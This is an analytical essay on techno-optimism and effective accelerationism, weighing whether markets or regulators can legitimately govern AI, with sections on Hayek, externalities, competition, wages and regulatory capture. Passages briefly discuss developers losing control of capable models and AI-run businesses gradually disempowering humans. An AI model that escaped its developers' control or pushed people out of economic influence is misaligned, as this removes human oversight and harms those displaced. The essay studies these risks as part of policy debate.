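# Techno-optimists and effective accelerationists on markets, regulation and legitimate power over AI

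## Who are the techno-optimists and effective accelerationists, and what do they want?

Techno-optimism and effective accelerationism are closely related outlooks that took hold in the American technology industry in the early 2020s. Adherents believe that technology, driven by competition in free markets, is the main source of human progress and should advance faster, and they oppose central control over the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls his version "techno-optimism" and set it out in an October 2023 essay. A few pseudonymous writers, chiefly the physicist Guillaume Verdon, started effective accelerationism, or "e/acc" (pronounced "ee-ack"), on Twitter in May 2022.

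Both camps define themselves against people who think that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, whom they call "doomers". Many people in the industry shared this worry. In March 2023, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Over a thousand people initially signed the call, many of them AI technologists. The dispute is about both how dangerous AI is and who may decide how it develops: the firms that build it and their customers, or public authorities acting for everyone else.

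### Andreessen, his firm and the manifesto

Andreessen co-founded the software company Netscape in the 1990s and later, with Ben Horowitz, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. A venture firm buys shares in young companies and profits when some of them grow very large. Mother Jones reports that a16z has invested in dozens of AI companies, so it stands to lose from rules that make AI startups slower or more expensive to build. This interest does not refute Andreessen's arguments, but readers may fairly question his motives, just as he questions those of failing institutions when he accuses them of blocking progress to justify their own funding.

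On 16 October 2023, Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a sequel of about 5,000 words to his June essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His firm, a16z, hosts the manifesto on its website, above a notice that posts there express the views of individual staff and not those of the firm.

Andreessen's argument starts with growth, which he says has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He argues that markets turn technology into lower prices, which make everyone richer, and that material plenty allows for far more people, 50 billion or more. He thinks AI speeds up this whole process because it is a "universal problem solver". He therefore concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths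 AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

*Fortune* columnist David Meyer (2023) responded the next day in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. He asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. He also asked about the lives that AI might, just as theoretically, end. The second question is the stronger objection. Andreessen counts deaths from delaying AI but not any deaths from rushing it, so his charge of murder holds only for readers who already agree with him that the technology is safe.

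Andreessen lists his enemies near the end of the manifesto. They are "not bad people", he writes, "but rather bad ideas", and he describes a six-decade campaign of demoralisation under such names as "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He is especially angry about the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they have good evidence that it is safe, and blames it for the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale. The list also includes socialism, central planning, monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Andreessen is not an anarchist, since he expects markets to pay for basic research, welfare programmes and national defence, and wants the United States and its allies to be strong.

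Andreessen nonetheless calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". He says that its adherents include people on the left and the right, and that material abundance leaves people free to choose their own religion, politics and way of life. Meyer found this implausible, arguing that the course of a society's progress is inherently political. The manifesto supports Meyer's objection, because in it Andreessen rejects a universal basic income and names "statism" as an enemy, which are both political positions. At most, the disclaimer means that Andreessen does not tell people how to live once they are rich, but who gets to choose how society becomes rich is still a political matter.

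### The origins of e/acc

Verdon is a Canadian who worked on quantum computing and then at Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. In mid-2026 he described how the movement began on Manifold, the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast. He felt watched at work and wanted to think aloud without his employer or his reputation affecting the response, so he opened an anonymous account called "Beff Jezos", a name he hoped would point anyone curious about his identity towards Amazon. Long audio discussions on Twitter followed, and one of them led to a first blog post. Verdon and another pseudonymous writer, "bayeslord", then wrote the fuller *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Verdon wrote his part in the two weeks before he founded Extropic, a company that designs a new kind of energy-saving chip for AI, so he too has a financial interest in the technology.

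The name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the risks of AI. In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord start from physics, describing life, companies and economies as systems that survive by capturing energy. They conclude that free competition will adapt better than any central controller.

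The label "e/acc" spread well beyond its inventors. The New Atlantis reports that it caught the attention of Andreessen, Y Combinator president Garry Tan, and several other founders and investors, some of whom added it to their online names. In one informal Twitter poll, supporters split about evenly between left and right. Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of more than fifty "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism", whose work he recommends in place of footnotes. The list includes @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord alongside Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek. The public did not yet know who was behind either account. *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Verdon in December 2023, and a year later he was giving interviews under his own name, including Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

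The public persona of e/acc's founders may not match their beliefs. Verdon told Manifold that he had deliberately taken the position furthest from prevailing opinion to pull the debate towards the middle, and that he wrote for reach because nobody reads a nuanced tweet. His longer texts and interviews are therefore better evidence of his views than his slogans. Both founders have also said repeatedly that they support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The New Atlantis reports that Bayeslord called such work valuable and added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

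### The debt to Nick Land

Both texts borrow from Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as a runaway process that would eventually leave humans behind. Andreessen takes from him the term "techno-capital machine", meaning technology and markets working together, and names him as a patron saint. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* credits Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Verdon still held this view in 2026, when he called himself "Landian" in the sense that he believes capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm.

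Neither of them adopts Land's bleakness. Vincent Lê, a scholar of Land's work, argues in *The No-Human Future* (2026) that accelerationists who dream of technology lifting humanity to near paradise misunderstand accelerationism.

Land's influence also shows in e/acc's talk of inevitability. Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If that were literally true, there would be little point in campaigning against regulation. In the 2026 interview, Verdon replies that people cannot halt progress but can cause a great deal of needless suffering and oppression by trying. This weaker claim explains the campaigning, and it also implies that political choices affect how the technology arrives and who is harmed.

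### Whom the machines are for

The two outlooks differ on the place of human beings. Andreessen writes, "The techno-capital machine works for us. All the machines work for us." He believes people are and always will be the masters of technology, and he measures success by falling prices, higher living standards and a growing population.

Verdon and bayeslord, by contrast, say in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence and life. They compare attachment to the human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Verdon calls himself one of the movement's "post-humanists", who think consciousness must move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He measures success by the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they capture, so a civilisation of machines could rank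 very high.

*Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), an early criticism published in Palladium, says that e/acc in effect aims to speed up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". That overstates what Verdon intends. He told Manifold that he expects some people to remain biological, some to alter their genes with the help of AI, and some to merge with machines, alongside machines with no tie to humans at all. He wants humans and AIs to live in symbiosis. But he also said that he was "at peace with all these paths", that those who stand still will die out, and that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics. Someone who reasons this way need not want human extinction, but has no strong reason to object to it as long as intelligence keeps growing. Andreessen, who recommends Verdon and Land to his readers, never addresses the difference.

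### Where they stand in 2026

Andreessen's firm has kept the manifesto in circulation. On 1 January 2026 it reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast conversation about the essay, with an introduction that presents it as a challenge to prevailing pessimism. A reissue is weaker evidence of the firm's current views than a new statement would be, but it doesn't suggest that the firm has backed away from the manifesto.

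The firm has also given a platform to e/acc and to one of its friendlier critics. In April 2026, a16z posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?*, a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin's alternative, d/acc, favours speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies first. The show notes to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describe e/acc as pushing progress forward as fast as possible, and d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control.

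Verdon told Manifold that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance with central authority is important. He argues that because so little information reaches the top of a large system, the top should make only a few broad decisions, much as the US Federal Reserve makes a single choice and leaves the rest to companies. He allows that AI might one day need some regulation of this kind, but he thinks none is best until people understand how the technology works, and he approves of the Trump administration's policy so far. He most fears a wide gap in AI capability between one company or country and the rest, because the leader could then dominate everyone else. To prevent this, he wants open-source AI and for everyone to own a personal AI and the computer it runs on.

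### Legitimacy

That fear about power raises the question of when anyone may rightly hold it over others. Philosophers call this right legitimacy. An armed gang may have the ability to control people, but that doesn't give it the right to. Competence doesn't give someone that right either. If a stranger invests your savings brilliantly without asking you, they still had no right to touch them.

Philosophers have based the right to rule on different grounds. John Locke based it on consent, arguing in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Joseph Raz based it on good results. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that an authority is normally justified if following its directives helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. Philip Pettit based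 it on accountability, arguing in *On the People's Terms* (2012) that a state is legitimate when the people who live under it share equally in controlling what it does. A ruler can meet one of these standards and fail another, for example by governing well without being accountable to anyone.

Neither Andreessen nor the *Notes* offers a theory of legitimacy. Both argue mostly about what works, so any claim that they think markets have the *right* to settle how AI develops is a reconstruction of their view. Several passages suggest that reading, most plainly Andreessen's attack on experts, whom he calls "unelected, and unaccountable" and accuses of "playing God with everyone else's lives". This goes beyond complaining about results, because calling experts unelected denies their right to decide even when they are correct. Investors and founders are unelected too, and Meyer remarked that the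 line should amuse anyone who had watched Silicon Valley over the past couple of decades. Andreessen could reply that the market holds them accountable in a way, since he writes that a seller who loses its buyers must change or leave the market.

He also comes close to the other two grounds. He appeals to consent when he writes that both sides gain from a market exchange "or it doesn't happen", and to good results when he makes claims about poverty and living standards. Verdon would find it harder to appeal to good results. If the benefit goes to civilisation or intelligence at large, it gives the people living under a power no particular reason to accept that power.

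Verdon's own remarks on who should rule suggest different views. In a footnote to the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he and bayeslord imagine an archipelago of "network states", online communities with different systems of government that compete for members and capital. People could consent by joining and withdraw consent by leaving, although he and bayeslord value the scheme because competition would produce governments that function well. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, reported "Beff Jezos" as saying that the two billionaires had earned the right to shape that future. This claim bases their right on what they have achieved, without requiring the consent of the people affected. By 2026 Verdon was warning Manifold that central control over what AI systems may tell people would "lose accountability and destroy democracy".

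## Can market competition make power over AI legitimate?

Andreessen and the founders of e/acc give four reasons for letting competition decide how AI develops: it draws on knowledge no central authority has, punishes companies that serve people badly, gives most of the benefit to the public, and adapts as evolution does. To show that AI companies hold their power legitimately, these arguments would also have to cover people who never agreed to that power and may be hurt by it.

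### Dispersed knowledge

The first argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who pointed out in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is sailing half empty. People can't pass all of this to a central planner, because it doesn't fit into statistics and keeps changing. Prices let them coordinate anyway. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Andreessen concludes that the centre "knows nothing" and that central planning is bound to fail.

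Verdon and bayeslord go further in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They describe society as a chaotic system that a government could not steer even if it watched everybody, because regulators rely on models simple enough for humans to understand. They add that a central authority is a single point of failure, since corruption at the top damages everything below it.

These are good reasons not to let officials decide what each AI company builds, for whom and at what price. But a rule that every developer must test its models for dangerous abilities leaves those decisions with the developer. Hayek drew this distinction himself in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he compared general rules to a highway code, which regulates how people drive but lets them choose where they go. He thought that building regulations and factory laws, wise or unwise, fitted liberal principles as long as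 they were permanent and did not favour or harm particular people. He also called bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours "fully compatible with the preservation of competition". He thought the only question about such rules was whether their benefits outweighed their costs.

Hayek also accepted in 1945 that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he warned that choosing them is itself a problem. One such scientific question is whether a model could help an amateur make a virus more infectious, and people don't learn the answer by using the model to write emails.

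A follower of Hayek could reply that AI changes too fast for officials to keep up, and that the people who understand a new model best work for the company that built it. This is a fair objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to rules that make companies disclose what they know.

Licensing, under which a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models, is harder to reconcile with Hayek. He called it a privilege when only people chosen by an authority have the right to produce something. He also distrusted laws that depend on words such as "fair" or "reasonable", because such words let officials decide each case as they see fit. On his principles, a licence that any developer can get by passing a published test is better than one an agency can refuse at its discretion. His argument limits the form of regulation without ruling it out.

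### Market discipline and people who never buy

The second argument is about accountability: a company that fails its customers must improve or go out of business. This works well when customers can judge a product and switch to another, but it gives no power to anyone else. Economists call the effects of a transaction on people outside it externalities. If criminals use a company's model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients may never have bought anything from the company, in which case they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. They didn't consent to the risk either. Andreessen's point that both sides gain from an exchange doesn't apply to them, because they weren't part of the exchange.

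Hayek recognised this problem too. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that prices stop being a good guide when owners don't pay for the damage that their property does to others. His examples include deforestation and factory smoke. He accepted that in such cases direct regulation by an authority has to replace prices.

Defenders of markets can answer that victims should be able to sue. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and no official has to approve its products first. The investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, prefers liability to advance approval. Liability works for many ordinary accidents, but fails when the damage is much larger than the company can pay.

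Suppose, for example, that a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected loss is $100 billion. If the company is worth $1 trillion, the courts can't take more than that from it, so it can expect to pay at most $10 billion. A $50 billion precaution that removed the risk entirely would benefit society, but a company that cares only about profit would skip it because it costs more than the damages the company could expect to pay. Other people would then bear at least $90 billion of the expected loss.

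A government could make the company buy insurance, which would provide more money for victims and give the insurer a reason to check the company's precautions. But liability is least effective against the catastrophes that "doomers" fear most, because no insurer could pay out $10 trillion and compensation is no use to people who have died.

A techno-optimist could point out that elections leave people out as well. An American model may harm someone in Kenya, who has no vote in the United States whether or not Congress regulates AI. This is a good reason to doubt that any one government's approval could make power over AI legitimate for the whole world. But elections still have an advantage over markets, because Americans affected by AI can vote even if they never buy anything from an AI company.

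Hayek also warned against judging power only by its source. He told those who thought that power from a democratic majority could not be arbitrary that "it is not the source but the limitation of power" that matters. The same reasoning applies to companies, because winning all its customers fairly doesn't limit what a company can do with the power they have given it.

### How much competition is there?

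Customers can discipline a company only if they can switch to another. Andreessen states that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels." Hayek thought competition needed more help, and in *The Road to Serfdom* he wanted the law to stop private groups from keeping newcomers out of a trade. But he denied that technology makes monopoly inevitable. He cited a 1941 US government inquiry that found little evidence that the efficiency of large firms was destroying competition, and he observed that would-be monopolists often get the state to help them.

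AI is a hard case for Hayek's optimism. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes enormous computing power, and some parts of the supply chain for it have few competitors or none. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Nvidia is the leading seller of processors for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud computing businesses.

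Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that seven technology giants, including four American companies, control leading AI research along with a handful of other corporations. He names the companies but gives no market shares, and he leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which build frontier models but rely on larger companies for computing. He also recounts how government research spending and tax relief helped the American industry grow, so its leaders don't owe their position to free competition alone.

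There is more competition between the models themselves. Several companies build frontier models, and some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. People who can run a model like this have an alternative if a large company raises its prices or cuts them off, which is good evidence for Andreessen's view. But the alternative is limited, because developers of open-weight models still need advanced chips and can stop releasing their models whenever they like.

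More competition also does little to protect bystanders, even if it makes AI companies more accountable to their customers. Bystanders are no safer with ten dangerous models on the market than with one, and a company racing its rivals may cut its testing short and put them at greater risk.

### Who gets the benefit and who has control

Andreessen's third argument relies on a finding by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of technology keep only about 2% of the value it creates. The other 98% goes to society, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

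He reports the number correctly. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) estimates how much of the gain from new technology American businesses outside farming kept as extra profit between 1948 and 2001. It concludes that they kept a tiny fraction and that consumers received most of the benefit. NBER's summary of the research, *Who Gains from Innovation?*, puts the innovators' share at 2.2%. Nordhaus calculates that innovators capture about 7% of the gain at first and that their share then declines. Because the result is an average across many industries over half a century, and the data end two decades before ChatGPT, it doesn't establish how much AI companies will keep.

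According to NBER, Nordhaus also applied his estimate to the internet boom. He calculated that if the new internet entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the gains from their sector, their companies' value would have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to the stock market's actual rise between 1995 and 2000. Since innovators usually keep 2.2%, a 90% share is hard to believe. Investors who pay high prices for AI companies today are similarly betting that AI will create enormous value, or that its makers will keep far more than 2% of it. If its makers do keep that much, Andreessen's argument fails.

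Even if the 2% figure holds for AI, it only describes how the value is shared. Suppose a company supplies a town with water so cheaply that the residents get 98% of the value. The company can still decide whose water to cut off. Similarly, an AI company decides which requests its model refuses, which customers to drop and when a new model is safe enough to release. Low prices don't meet Raz's standard either, because they don't show that people do better by following the company's decisions than by relying on their own judgement.

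Andreessen's best reply is that competition reduces a company's control just as it reduces its profit. Once rivals have copied a product, nobody depends on its inventor. This is plausible if rivals can catch up quickly, but much less so if the leading company can use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. Such a lead would be close to the gap in capability that Verdon says he fears most.

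### Evolution and the "will of the universe"

The fourth argument comes from e/acc. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Verdon and bayeslord claim that the laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. They want society to follow this tendency, which they call the "will of the universe".

They support their case for competition with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. As they put it, the average fitness of a population, meaning success at reproducing or growing, changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. They conclude that regulation slows progress by making companies more alike.

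To see how the theorem works, suppose that cautious and fast companies start with equal shares of a market. Each year, cautious companies stay the same size (a growth factor of 1.0) and fast companies grow by 20% (a factor of 1.2). The average growth factor in the first year is (1.0 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.10. By the end of that year, fast companies make up 1.2 / 2.2, or about 54.5%, of the market, so the average for the second year is 0.455 × 1.0 + 0.545 × 1.2, or about 1.109. The increase of about 0.009 equals the first year's variance (0.01) divided by its average (1.10), which is Fisher's result for this simple case.

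The answer is the same whether the fast companies grow by inventing better medicines or by dumping waste in a river, because the calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. The example also undermines the claim that free competition preserves variety. If the growth rates stay the same, the fast strategy makes up more than 97% of the total after 20 years, and the average has almost stopped rising. Variety lasts only if new strategies keep appearing, and a dominant company may be able to prevent that.

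A deeper problem is the step from "is" to "ought". As the philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, facts about what happens don't by themselves establish what should happen. A reader commenting on the *Notes* gives the example of a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body feed younger living things. Even if the doctor is right about the ecology, that isn't a good reason to let her die.

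Verdon could stop appealing to the will of the universe and argue that if people want civilisation to survive, they should keep experimenting. Many people would accept this, but its moral justification would come from a human goal rather than from physics. It also wouldn't justify every experiment, since one that destroyed civilisation would end all the others.

### Choosing which technologies come first

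Some critics share the techno-optimists' enthusiasm for technology. In June 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Andreessen's earlier essay on AI with "Contra Marc Andreessen on AI". Patel agreed that technology has greatly improved human life and that careless regulation could do more harm than good, but he complained that Andreessen had not engaged with the worry that developers may fail to control very capable models. This worry also applies to the market argument, because customers influence an AI system by putting pressure on the company that makes it, and they lose that influence if the company can't control the system.

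In November 2023 Buterin published "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin wants technology to advance, but he doesn't think that maximising profit will automatically produce the right technologies in the right order. Under d/acc, defensive technologies such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software would come first. He explains this choice with a comparison to geography, in which people in mountainous country can protect themselves and live freely, while people on an open plain must conquer or be conquered.

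If d/acc worked, people would need a powerful company or government less to keep them safe, so fewer of them would have to accept anyone's power over AI. But many tools, such as AI that finds flaws in software, help attackers as well as defenders. Someone also has to pay for defences that don't make a profit. Donors and volunteers can do some of this without a central planner, but they may not keep up with companies that have far more money.

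### When the economy no longer needs workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about relying on markets, arguing that they serve people largely because people do the work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People can buy coffee because they earn money by working, and farmers and baristas supply it to earn money themselves.

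If AI could do almost all work more cheaply, people would lose their main source of income, much of their influence as customers, and the leverage they get from strikes. Nobody would have to plan this. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, so the competition that Andreessen relies on to keep companies serving people would push them to stop doing so.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could end. In the milder one, people live well on investments or government payments but have less and less say over what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities while the economy booms.

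Andreessen answers that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology" in a properly free market. The idea, from the economist David Ricardo, is that even someone who is the best in the world at everything gains by buying most things from other people, because their own time has better uses. By the same logic, people would still find work if AI were better at every job.

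But having a job doesn't guarantee a decent wage. Suppose an AI needs $2 of computing to do what a bookkeeper does in an hour. An employer who wants only the finished accounts won't pay the bookkeeper more than $2 an hour. Restrepo (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which computing can do all economically valuable work. In the model, wages eventually approach the value that the computing needed to replace a worker could produce elsewhere, and labour's share of national income approaches zero.

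Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human work, could change this. *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates this risk with horses, which people still keep for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

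Optimists reply that computing may stay scarce. If other uses for it are valuable enough, the computing needed to replace the bookkeeper for an hour might cost $200, and the bookkeeper could earn a good living. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* describes the fear among technologists that people will end up on welfare paid for by the owners of AI, but takes a more hopeful view. Comparative advantage can't settle which view is right, because that depends on how expensive computing is compared with food, housing and energy. Even good wages might not preserve people's influence, since labour's share of income can shrink towards zero while wages rise.

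Andreessen opposes a universal basic income because he thinks the state would farm people like "zoo animals". Kulveit and colleagues fear that the economy itself could leave people in a similar position, like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They don't expect governments to reliably prevent this, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needs their work.

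Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance. He argues that they include only the feedback that makes the problem worse, so in their account society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people who see their livelihoods disappearing may organise and demand new laws, which would slow the process. Kulveit and colleagues do consider this, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making it harder for people to act together. The long stability of labour's share of income suggests that the process has not gone far, but no one has seen an economy that can do without human workers, so history can't show which side is right. If Jedlička is right, collective political action would save people, and much of it would be the kind of interference with markets that Andreessen opposes.

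## Is AI safety regulation a power grab by incumbents and doomers?

Even if markets can't make power over AI legitimate, Andreessen and Verdon may still be right to distrust regulation. If safety rules mainly serve large companies and the people who warn of disaster, they would only move power from one unaccountable group to another. This suspicion took hold in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate his own industry.

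### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that models above some level of capability might need a government licence. He suggested a new agency that could grant licences and take them away from companies that broke safety standards. He added that he was talking about future models and didn't want to hold back startups or open-source developers.

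In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described how such a system could work. Experts, companies and consumer representatives would write safety standards, developers would report to a regulator on the models they were building, and the regulator would penalise those who broke the rules. For the riskiest models, a company might also need a licence before release, much as drug companies need approval before selling a medicine. It might even need one before development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use new models internally first. American law similarly requires builders of experimental aircraft to get a special certificate even for test flights.

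Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the risk justified. They also anticipated much of the case against licensing, warning that it could concentrate power in the companies that held licences and that corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse it. They added that regulators who rely on companies for expertise might come to favour those companies. They suggested subsidies for small developers, powers to stop firms abusing a dominant position, and institutions that could stand up to private interests. But they left open where the regulator should sit and who should oversee it, and a regulator's independence depends heavily on both. Seven of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the proposal itself drew on the kind of industry expertise they worried regulators would rely on.

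### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen had already attacked such ideas in June. He complained, in remarks quoted by Fortune (2023), that the "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) explained the demand for regulation with a theory that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Yandle's example was laws banning alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers made money because their legal competitors had to close for the day, and the two groups never had to meet.

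Andreessen sets the story during Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by startups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it to prevent another financial crisis, but the biggest banks grew even bigger afterwards.

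That example is weaker than it looks, because the biggest banks grew partly by buying failing rivals in 2008, two years before the act, and the act put its strictest requirements on the largest banks. Yandle's theory also explains why some rules pass and last, not whether they do any good. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drinking even though it enriches bootleggers. Opponents of regulation can form the same kind of alliance, since people who oppose it on principle have allies who profit from its absence, including venture firms that invest in AI.

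Verdon and bayeslord's warning that a central authority is a single point of failure applies here whatever anyone's motives are today. A licensing agency would be an obvious target for corruption, since a company that won over one office could block all its rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a regulator can be captured without corruption, and that AI companies aren't the only ones who would try. Universities, lawyers, banks, media companies and the healthcare industry could all lose income to AI, so they would have reason to press a central regulator to slow it down.

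Andreessen still wants governments to enforce existing laws against hacking, theft, terrorism and biological weapons, and says that if someone finds a harmful use of AI that is still legal, "we ban that use". He also wants them to work with companies on defences against attack and to help the West beat China in AI. He opposes special protection for large companies, government help for startups and any regulatory barrier to open-source AI.

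The charge that AI safety regulation is a power grab combines three claims: that the people asking for regulation are serving themselves, that the rules would keep newcomers out regardless of intent, and that regulators have no right to decide. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them could be true without the others.

### Do the people who warn about AI serve themselves?

An AI company's hope of profiting from regulation is a reason to look for independent opinions about the risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Similarly, if an electrician says your wiring is dangerous and offers to replace it for $10,000, you have a reason to ask another electrician who won't get the job, but not to believe that the wiring is safe. Andreessen accepts part of this argument, writing that bootleggers exploit Baptists even when the Baptists are right, and that it isn't enough to attack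 people's motives.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) looks for independent opinions in a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. By his account, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

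The exact share depends on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an earlier round by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked about extreme outcomes in several ways. Between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and worried people may have been keener to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who came to regret taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. His objection is a good reason not to treat the 10% figure as a measurement. But the surveys do establish that many researchers outside the companies are worried, which is all they are needed for here.

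More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that, if nothing changed, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on frontier models.

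Andreessen responds to the experts by saying that universities and charities pay people to be doomers, which turns some Baptists into bootleggers. This may be true of a few people, but most of the researchers in these surveys make a living from AI research, and a slowdown could hurt their careers. If a financial stake discredited an opinion, it would also discredit the opinions of engineers who say that AI is safe and of the investors who fund them.

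Alexander also points to people who gave up money or influence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 so he could warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander isn't neutral, since he and Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may kill everyone, but readers can check the resignations for themselves. He also mentions a counterexample, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

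The heads of the companies also expressed these fears before they had anything to sell. Alexander cites a 2013 discussion in which Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, debated how to prevent superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. Amodei didn't work in technology at the time. In a February 2015 blog post, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

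This makes it very unlikely that they invented the danger to sell products or keep rivals out. But someone who has sincerely feared AI since 2013 may still prefer, perhaps without noticing, the safety rules that are easiest for their own company to follow.

### Which companies wanted the rules?

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which counts against the claim that large companies want regulation to protect them from competitors. The bill, which the state legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. a16z also opposed it. Anthropic criticised an early version, but after amendments it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.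 Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

So most of the supposed bootleggers were on Andreessen's side. He could reply that a company can dislike one bill and still want another, and that SB 1047 threatened companies with lawsuits, whereas a licence might have protected them. That is possible, but it fits poorly with Altman's testimony to another Senate hearing in May 2025, when he said that making companies get government approval before releasing powerful models would be disastrous.

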